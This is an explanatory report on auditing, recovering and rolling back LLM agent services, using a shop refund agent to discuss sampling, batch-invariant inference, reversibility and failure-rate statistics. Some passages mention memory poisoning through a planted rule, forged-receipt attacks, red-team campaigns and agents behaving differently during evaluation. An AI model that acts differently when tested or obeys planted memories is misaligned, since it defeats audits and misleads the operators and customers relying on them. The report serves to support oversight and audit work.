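# Auditing, recovering and undoing the work of non-deterministic AI services

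## What do audit, recovery and undo take for granted?

Many companies now run services in which a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, does work that employees or ordinary software used to do. Such a service is non-deterministic, meaning it can produce different outputs or actions from what its user regards as the same input. People have long used audit, recovery and undo to keep software under control. An audit is an independent check of whether a system does what its owner claims. Recovery brings a system back after a failure, and undo reverses a change that somebody regrets. Accountants and engineers developed these methods for programs that produce the same result from the same input and whose earlier state an operator can restore. Both conditions hold less well for language-model services. It is unclear what can replace the parts that fail,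 and whether an operator can still add the replacement after something has gone wrong.

### A refund agent

The model only takes in and produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can take actions over many steps as well as write. A tool call is a request the agent makes to another program, such as a database write, a payment or an email.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to process refunds. The agent handles 10,000 requests a day and can read orders, issue refunds, edit customer records and send emails. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent makes four tool calls to look up the order, refund £40, add a note to the customer's record and email a confirmation. The trace of that run is the ordered record of everything in it: the customer's message, the model's outputs, the tool calls, their results and any approval an employee gave.

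Now suppose the kettle was never broken. The shop has a copy of its customer database from last night. This copy is a checkpoint, a saved state to which the shop can return the system. Going back to a checkpoint, or to an earlier version of the software, is a rollback. Rolling back the database removes the note from the customer's record, along with every other change since last night, but leaves the £40 in the customer's account. To get the money back, the shop needs a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. Here that is a new £40 charge, which the customer may dispute. If the agent errs in one request out of a thousand, the shop has ten such cases a day.

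*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns under "accountability risks" that "even when prompts appear identical, agents may generate different actions", whether through chance in the model, differences in the surrounding text it receives, or changes in the environment. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote this joint guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026.

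The agencies' other concerns are mostly about records. Agents may start secondary tasks or create further agents where operators cannot see them. Logs grow very large, and much of their content is repetitive or loosely structured. Tools may act outside the boundary that the operator watches. In one scenario, several agents jointly approve payments or update records, and when something goes wrong, nobody can easily establish which component or design choice was responsible. ASD's ACSC and its partners conclude that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should expect surprises and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The guidance is good evidence of what defenders worry about, but it is weak evidence of how often these problems happen, because the scenarios are hypothetical and the agencies give no failure rates.

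### Incidents and the usual response

For AI services, it makes sense to define an incident broadly, as an event in which a deployed or tested AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Security specialists usually mean something narrower. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) take their definition from federal law: an occurrence that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate a law or security policy. If the refund agent paid 300 customers in error, using permissions that the shop gave it and with no attacker involved, the event would fit this definition badly. In slides dated 14 May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) of NIST were still presenting two proposed definitions of an AI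 incident.

Incident response follows a familiar cycle. An organisation prepares, detects the incident, contains it (stops it from spreading, before repair begins), recovers, and learns from what happened. In an older version of the NIST guide, learning came at the end and fed the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues make it continuous, because incidents have become frequent and recovery, which used to take a day or two, now often takes weeks or months. US agencies have kept the cycle for AI agents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices in October, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. With agents, the trouble lies in what people assume when they carry out these stages.

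### The assumptions, one by one

**Audit assumes that a tested behaviour will recur.** Financial auditors have stated this assumption clearly in their standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* covers controls, which are the checks a company builds into its processes to prevent or catch errors, such as a program that blocks any refund larger than the original payment. Under the standard, an auditor tests a fully automated control like this one and records the result as a baseline. If the auditor verifies the next year that the control has not changed, and that the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work, the auditor may conclude that the control remains effective without repeating the test. The PCAOB's reason is that automated controls generally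 do not break down through human failure. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, AUASB (2021), likewise lists the consistent application of predefined business rules first among the benefits of information technology for a company's internal controls.

The PCAOB limits this shortcut. A program that calculates interest may depend on a table of rates, so an unchanged program can still give wrong results if the table is corrupted, and after some time the auditor has to establish the baseline again. These precautions all deal with changes to the system. But the refund agent may grant on Tuesday a request that it refused on Monday, even if the shop has not changed the model, its instructions, its tools or its data. In that respect it is more like a clerk than a table of rates. The PCAOB also considers the shortcut especially suitable for purchased software when the vendor lets nobody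 alter the code. A shop that rents its model over the internet is in nearly the opposite position, because the vendor can alter the model at will.

Tests can also mislead for reasons unrelated to chance. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so a behaviour that an auditor reproduces in every test could still be absent when customers use the service.

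**Programmers assume they can reproduce a fault when they debug it.** They run the input that caused the failure, change a line of code, run the input again, and accept the repair if the fault no longer appears. But Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Playbook Breaks*, a guide to AI incidents by consultants at Deloitte Italy, that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next.

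Suppose the refund agent pays out on a forged receipt, then rejects the same receipt when an engineer resubmits it. The fault may lie in something other than the receipt, or it might recur on the twentieth attempt. The engineer cannot tell from one run, and one clean run after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore want investigators to rely mainly on reconstructing events from logs. That makes the trace the main evidence, and a shop that kept no trace has very little evidence to work from. Conventional software also has faults that don't reliably recur, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two processes, but programmers can usually treat them as exceptions.

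**Recovery assumes a clean earlier state.** Nelson and colleagues list restoring systems from "clean backups" among the ordinary recovery operations. They ask responders to check the backups for signs of compromise before using them, and to check the restored systems before putting them online. For a web server, the meaning of "clean" is fairly clear: the files match the published release and contain no malware.

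In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions. They note that if an agent forgets everything after each task, its designer can reason about one task at a time and expect the agent to behave if its prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised. That reasoning fails once the agent has memory, because an attacker can plant a false memory during an ordinary interaction, and it may take effect long after the attacker's session has ended.

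Restoring from a backup assumes that some earlier state was good. If a customer gets the refund agent to store the sentence "gold members need no receipt" in March and the shop notices in June, every nightly backup since March contains the sentence, and a virus scan of those backups would find nothing. Restoring February's backup would erase three months of genuine records. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of stored information, and find that researchers have worked more on accumulating and retrieving such information than on recovering from errors in it. The problem is worse if the agent had the faulty tendency from its first day, because the shop then has no good earlier state to restore, even if its backups are intact.

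**Undo assumes that each change has an inverse.** This is nearly true in a word processor, because the program stores each edit and can apply the opposite one. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, gives the general definition from classical planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. An action *a* is reversible if some sequence of actions π restores the state *s* that preceded it, so that π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*, where *a*(*s*) is the state after the action. Editing a customer's address is reversible if the shop kept the old address, but sending the customer an email is not, because no sequence of tool calls can undo the customer's reading of it.

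*Revisable by Design* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of two kinds of state. The agent's epistemic state, *E*, is its context, the text that the model is currently working from. The world state, *W*, consists of the changes that the agent has made outside itself. An operator can always roll back *E* by cutting the context short, but can roll back *W* only in part, depending on the actions taken. Rolling back *E* alone can cause further harm. If the shop cuts the agent's context back to the moment before the £40 refund, the money is still gone, but the agent has lost its record of paying and may well pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent retries a request without knowing whether the provider has already carried it out, and creates a duplicate.

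In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed the problem of missing inverses by proposing the saga, a long transaction split into steps, each paired with a compensating action to run if a later step fails. A compensating action need not restore the original state, as an inverse would. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The message may correct what the recipient believes, but they have still read the notification. The same paper classes deleting an account's archives and completing a financial settlement as irreversible. An action is irreversible if no later action can undo or offset it at acceptable cost, so irreversibility depends partly on money. The shop might recover one wrong refund of £4,000 but write off a thousand wrong refunds of £4, because chasing each would cost more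 than it brought in.

An email is just as hard to recall when a deterministic program sends it, so this last failure does not come from non-determinism. The shop is exposed because it lets one service read, decide and act on the outside world thousands of times a day, with no employee in between.

### Randomness, unpredictability and opacity

It helps to distinguish randomness from unpredictability and opacity, because a service can have any one of them without the others. People tend to use "non-deterministic" for everything that makes a language model hard to manage.

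Randomness is variation in output when the input stays the same. If the shop submits one complaint a hundred times and the agent grants 93 refunds, the agent is random on that complaint, but the shop can still forecast fairly well how many refunds it will grant in the next thousand submissions. Some apparent randomness comes from differences in input that the user cannot see, which is why the agencies wrote that prompts "appear" identical. For example, two customers may type the same words, but the model receives them with different order histories.

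A behaviour is unpredictable when nobody foresaw it, even if it is repeatable. The refund agent might spend a year granting every request written in Portuguese, which would be a surprise only because nobody tested in Portuguese. ASD's ACSC and its partners discuss this separately from chance, under behaviour risks. They write that complex models can act in ways their creators did not expect, for instance by chaining tools together in an unanticipated order, and that this makes it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment.

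Opacity is the lack of an explanation. A complete trace may show that the agent read an order and then refused the refund, without showing what in the order led to the refusal. The reason could remain just as obscure even if the agent refused a refund on that order every time, as the shop expected.

The remedies differ accordingly. Repeating one test many times measures randomness, but it will never uncover the case of the Portuguese customers, so the shop needs different tests for them. Forcing the model to give the same answer each time, where that is possible, would make the engineer's work on the forged receipt much easier. However, it would not explain any of the refusals, and it could turn an occasional mistake into one the agent makes every time the same case comes up.

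## Why can the same request lead to different behaviour?

The same request can lead to different behaviour because of how the software picks each word, how the processor does the arithmetic, and what information the agent gathers from the world around it. An operator can remove the first two sources of variation almost completely, but the service then runs somewhat slower. The third is much harder to remove, and often nobody would want to remove it.

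### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The conversion uses the softmax function. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

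where the sum runs over all tokens and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator can choose. Suppose the refund agent has read a complaint and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "refund" with a score of 2, "ask" with 1 and "refuse" with 0.

| Temperature | refund | ask | refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

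The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1, the agent would refuse this complaint about nine times in a hundred, even with no fault in the system. In a chatbot, an unlikely token often changes only the wording, but in an agent it can change the next tool call.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how the draw works. The software gives each possible token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, generates a number in that interval, and takes the token whose stretch contains it. At temperature 1, the number 0.3 gives "refund" and 0.95 gives "refuse". The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. An operator can therefore repeat even a sampled answer exactly if the seed was recorded and nothing else has changed.

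As the temperature falls, the probability concentrates on the token with the highest score. The formula is undefined at zero, so most software simply takes the top token every time when the temperature is set to zero. This removes the random draw, but in practice the service is usually still not deterministic, though many people assume it must be.

### The order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives a simple example in its September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. On a computer, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1. The company also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the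 true total was zero.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the usual explanation for why a language model's answers vary at temperature zero is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a graphics chip works on thousands of additions in parallel, and the pieces finish in an unpredictable order. But when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit.

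The main cause is batching. A server processes requests from many customers together to keep the chip busy, and the software divides up the additions in whichever way is fastest for that batch size. In a large batch, each core of the chip can add up a whole row of numbers, but in a small batch the software may split a row among several cores to keep them all busy, then add the partial sums. This changes the rounding, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. A service has batch invariance if a request's result does not depend on which other requests share the processor. Serving software generally does not have batch invariance in its standard settings.

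The rounding differences are tiny and rarely matter. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions through four models 50 times each, on four types of chip, while other questions shared the batch. They tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of those probabilities stayed within 0.01% across the runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Almost all the large variations were in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

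Because of the softmax function, the noise matters most where two continuations are nearly tied. With two candidates at temperature 1, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability *p* of one of them by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. That is 0.25δ when *p* is 0.5, but only 0.01δ when *p* is 0.99. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, adding numbers in a slightly different order can put "butter" ahead. The model then generates the rest of the recipe from a different text.

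Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large version of Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 model. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company repeated the test with batch-invariant arithmetic routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. The tests used one prompt on one model, but only the routines changed between them, so the result is strong evidence that the original routines caused the differences.

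The fix made the service slower. In a separate test with a much smaller Qwen model on one chip, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42.

### What repeatable output costs

Batch-invariant routines also slow down requests that don't need them. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLM-42* using SGLang, a widely used serving program. Eleven simultaneous requests produced 931 tokens a second in total in the normal mode. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the total fell to 415.

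Their own method, published in January 2026, rests on the observation that the fast routines nearly always pick the right token anyway. It has three steps:

1. **Decode.** The server generates a few dozen tokens the fast way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. **Verify.** The same model processes those tokens again in a batch of fixed shape, so that the additions always happen in the same order. This is cheap, because a model can check many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one.
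3. **Roll back.** If the check disagrees with the fast version at some token, the server discards everything from there on, takes the token from the check and continues.

Suppose the fast version reads "Your refund is approved" and the check gives "pending" as the fourth word. The server keeps "Your refund is", adds "pending" and continues. Each check yields at least one accepted token, so the process cannot get stuck. The server also replaces the intermediate results it has stored for computing later tokens, since these could carry rounding differences forward even when the words match. It sends the customer only tokens that have passed the check, so nobody has acted on the discarded words. That makes this rollback safe, unlike rolling back a payment that someone may already have acted on.

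LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second when one of eleven requests had to be deterministic, within 3% of the normal mode. Gond and colleagues also ran batches of 4,096 requests in which every answer had to be repeatable. The server had to recompute 0.32% of the tokens for ordinary chats and 10.97% for long scientific articles, the worst case. When requests arrived over time, as in a live service, the share was typically above 6% because the batch size fluctuated more. At 12 requests a second, the median request took 2.15 seconds in the normal mode, 2.21 seconds with LLM-42 when 2% of requests needed repeatable output, and 4.64 seconds in SGLang's own deterministic mode. Each check in the LLM-42 prototype briefly pauses all requests on the server, including those that don't need repeatable output.

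Other groups have since looked for faster methods. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant routines can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%, and instead pads batches to standard shapes. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for each installation so that the ordinary routines always run the same way. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the fast routines, but fixes in advance the few choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. In the team's November tests, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

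Xin and colleagues also measured LLM-42 against their own system on live traffic. Its median response time was 15–20% longer when 2% of requests needed repeatable output, and about four to five times as long when all of them did. They were testing a rival system and used an adapted copy of its code, but the copy's speed was within about 1% of the original's on this kind of traffic. On these figures, speed is no longer a good reason for an operator with its own servers to reject deterministic output. An operator that rents its model is limited to what the vendor offers.

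### Memory, tools and the passage of time

Repeatable arithmetic helps only if the model receives the same text, and the text an agent sends to its model changes constantly. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, the memory and retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The agent's software assembles some of this into the context for each call to the model.

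On Monday, the agent looks up the order of the customer with the broken kettle and grants a refund. On Tuesday, the same message might fail because the order system times out, or because a colleague has edited the returns policy and the agent's search finds a different paragraph. The agent may also have stored a note about an earlier complaint. Or the 30-day return period may have ended at midnight, in which case the agent should refuse. The shop wants some of this variation, so an operator who sees two different outcomes has to find out what changed before calling either one an error.

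The result of a tool call depends on the call and on the state of the world when the agent makes it. A seed doesn't control that state, because it fixes only the random draws. In testing, an engineer can replace the world with a fixed copy. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) did so with ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and a product catalogue, that always returned the same result for the same input. Any remaining differences between runs had to come from the model. A live refund service can't work this way, because it has to act on current orders.

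The server's state can also affect the output. The server may reuse stored results from an earlier prompt, or process a long prompt in pieces whose size depends on the traffic. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that the whole serving system has to be deterministic, because even correct arithmetic routines can produce different results if the scheduler gives them different input.

Vendors can also change a rented model, and Joshi and colleagues point out that its name may stay the same. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. It offers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps customers notice changes on its side, but promises only "mostly consistent" results. Because the vendor supplies the code, it is not independent proof of which model answered.

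### Small differences over many steps

If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99.9% reliability per step, the chance that all 100 steps of a task succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. At 99% per step, it falls to 36.6%. The refund agent makes four tool calls per case, so at 99.9% reliability per call it would make at least one error in about 40 of its 10,000 daily cases.

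Real steps are not independent, because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases. More runs therefore finish without any error than the formula predicts. An agent may also notice a failed step and try again. But a wrong step changes the input to every later step, so a run that goes wrong may contain a series of harmful actions.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary between complete runs. Each configuration of a programming agent was run ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the configuration, the share of problems solved was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher in the best run than in the worst.

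The results for individual problems varied much more. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If every attempt at every problem had the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 0.5% of the problems all five times. So it solves some problems reliably and others only sometimes, and a customer can't tell from the average score which kind their problem is.

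Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between two runs but did not make the scores steadier. For DeepSWE-preview on a simpler agent program, the median position of that difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th, still very early in the run. In one case at temperature zero, two runs of a task to change a class in Django, a web programming framework, were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

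Bjarnason and colleagues used ordinary serving software and a commercial service, neither of which guaranteed batch invariance. Their results therefore show that setting the temperature to zero is not enough to guarantee the same behaviour, but they do not show how a fully deterministic server would have performed.

### Would deterministic inference solve the problem?

There is a good case for making inference (running a trained model) deterministic. An engineer with the full record of a model call, such as the one that accepted the forged receipt, could rerun it and get the same tokens, then change one thing and see whether the fault disappears. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that outside scrutiny also requires a repeatable process. Nobody can audit an enormous model by reading it, so outsiders have to check that the declared inputs produce the claimed outputs.

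However, Xin and colleagues guarantee matching output only when the model, installation and settings are the same. Replaying a whole agent run also requires the recorded tool results. Anyone who did not save the seed and context at the time may be unable to reconstruct them.

A more serious limitation is that repeating one answer does not help to predict the next. Cryptographic hash functions are deterministic, yet changing one letter of the input changes the output completely. Language models are far less sensitive to small changes, but determinism is not the reason. If a deterministic refund agent grants a request about a broken kettle, the shop knows that the agent will grant it again given exactly the same context. The shop has no guarantee about a broken toaster, or about the same kettle if the message contains a spelling mistake, and customers almost never send the same text twice.

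*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives a rough measure of this effect. At temperature zero, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with identical prompts, and in 57% when the researchers altered the prompt slightly. For a small Llama model, the figures were 9% and 27%. These figures include any change in the output's wording, so they overstate how often the substance changed. Deterministic inference would remove the variation between runs with identical prompts, but altered prompts could still produce different answers.

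Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that forced determinism does harm. A language model assigns probabilities to a range of possible answers, and an auditor who gets one fixed answer per prompt learns little about the rest. They report that such tests underestimate rare but dangerous outputs, and that models which look perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail on paraphrases. In the three-token example, a test at temperature zero would show "refund" every time, so the auditor would miss the 9% refusal rate of a live service running at temperature 1. Determinism also makes a successful attack repeatable.

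Much of this objection is to testing each prompt once at temperature zero, which is only one way to be deterministic. Joshi and colleagues define the strictest form of determinism as excluding sampling, but a server can sample and still be repeatable if it fixes the seed. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at temperature 1 and reproduced all of them bit for bit while other requests shared the batch. An auditor with such a server could run one complaint under a thousand different seeds, see the range of decisions, and replay any refusal that looked wrong. The auditor would have to use the same temperature as the live service and choose the seeds, since a shop could otherwise pick seeds that made its service look good.

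Seeded sampling also avoids the loss of quality that temperature zero can cause. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with the same agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral 2, did equally well at its usual temperature and at zero. But using seeds does not resolve the objection about paraphrases.

A shop may not need identical text. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between runs matter only if they affect properties relevant to the process. Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero on standard software, under three levels of load. The text of the solution changed with the load on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33.

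The wording of the refund agent's confirmation email can vary freely, but the payee, the amount and the decision matter a great deal. Ordinary software can check the payee and whether the refund exceeds the price of the kettle, but not whether the kettle was broken. The shop therefore has to test the agent repeatedly to find out how much its decisions vary.

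## What can an audit show about a system that varies?

An audit can show roughly how often such a system fails on a particular set of cases. Suppose the online shop hires an auditor to check the refund agent. The auditor collects old complaints for which experienced staff agree on the right outcome, lets the agent handle them in a copy of the shop's systems, and counts the wrong decisions. This gives a failure rate with a margin of error instead of a pass or a fail.

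A single run is a poor basis for judging how an agent handles a case. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small Llama model refuses requests, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature for each prompt. Judged against the majority result of the 20, a single run was wrong for about 7.5% of prompts, and three runs were wrong for about 5%. The majority result can also hide rare errors. If an agent rejects a forged receipt in 19 runs out of 20, the majority result is correct, but the agent still pays out on about one in 20 forgeries.

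### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent handles 3,000 test cases without an error. If it fails on each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest *p* that would still give a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* clean runs the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

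For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. At 10,000 requests a day, the agent's perfect score is compatible with about ten wrong decisions a day. An agent with that error rate would complete the audit with no errors about one time in twenty. The auditor would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one wrong decision a day. Three errors in 3,000 runs also give a wide 95% interval, about 0.02% to 0.29%, or 2 to 29 wrong decisions a day.

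The rule is well established in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies apply it, under regulatory requirements, to side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, but also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. That question matters just as much for AI services, where the grader is often another language model. If the grader catches only half of the wrong refunds, 3,000 runs with no recorded failures put the upper limit on the true failure rate at 0.2%, or twenty a day. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for this by having people label a small sample to measure the grader's errors. The auditor then adjusts the pass mark for the large sample that only the grader has seen.

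Clean results can be informative, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out when. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of answering all 520 without a harmful response, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59.4%.

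How many runs are enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who initially thinks a given failure rate and half that rate are equally likely, and for whom releasing the worse system is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator needs 915 runs without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

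Developers often report whether a model solves a task at least once in *k* attempts, a measure they call pass@*k*. A customer of the refund agent cares more about pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If every attempt has the same success probability *p*, and attempts are independent, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* is *p*ᵏ. With eight attempts they differ enormously:

| Success per attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
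|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43.0% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92.3% |

Pass@*k* is a suitable measure for a programmer who can test eight candidate programs and keep the one that works, but not for the shop, which can't issue eight refunds and keep only the correct one.

The most relevant measurements are in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The tasks came from two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations, and GAIA sets general tasks that require browsing and handling files.

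They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. By this measure, consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, although the newest models broke the rules much less often overall.

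The formula is severe, giving four successes in five runs a score of only 0.36. The customer-service results also come from just 26 tasks, because the group dropped 24 others that contained errors. So the study is good evidence that high average scores can hide inconsistency, but the shop can't use it to work out its own failure rate.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. At a low temperature, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the same answer at least nine times on 98% of the questions, but that answer was wrong on 18% of all the questions. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer were typically consistent on only 50–80% of questions.

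A shop may also struggle to tell which model is the most consistent. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how reliably they extracted the same structure from a prompt, then recomputed the ranking many times on random resamples of the prompts. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the top-ranked model stayed first in only 68%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately and setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Setting the minimums in advance at least prevents a tester from choosing the pass mark after seeing the scores.

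### Where the calculation breaks

The rule of three assumes that each test run is an independent draw from the same mix of cases the agent will meet in service. Real audits break this assumption in several ways, most of which make the agent look safer than it is.

The test cases may differ from real use, for example if the auditor leaves out the customers who write in Portuguese. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Kaur interprets this gap cautiously, because the queries came from ordinary users and the test prompts may well resemble what attackers write.

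Failures may also cluster in particular cases. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 120 complaints, each run 25 times. Statisticians allow for this clustering with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same case. With *m* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 3,000 runs are about as informative as 880 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 0.34%, or 34 wrong decisions a day. If the agent always decided a given complaint the same way, the auditor would have only 120 independent observations, and the bound would be 2.5%.

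Repeating a case still shows how much the agent varies on it, but further repeats eventually add little. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that failure estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Beyond that, the auditor should spend the money on testing new complaints.

An average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker, who chooses the input and can keep trying. If a forged receipt succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, somebody who submits it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one payout. A skilled attacker will also change the receipt after each refusal. Auditors can imitate this, but then they have to count trials differently. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert, each adapted to the last reply, as one trial.

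One such trial can still provide strong evidence if it separates acceptable systems from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the system under test, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would provide far less evidence. To estimate how often a campaign breaks unsafe systems, the auditor has to try it on a system known to be vulnerable, and few developers report doing so.

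Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. When an agent survives a search for weaknesses, the auditor learns that this particular search strategy failed to find any. Their proof extends this result to every sizeable group of cases only if the strategy would eventually find a weak group whenever one exists.

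Finally, the model may change after the audit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Sarkar could not repeat the ranking of eight models because the host had withdrawn four of them within ten weeks.

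A change of settings alone may invalidate an audit result. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was partly harmful. Such a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. With reasoning switched on, its answers to the test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and doing so after an audit could expose a fault that an audit run with reasoning on could not have caught.

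### Models that recognise tests

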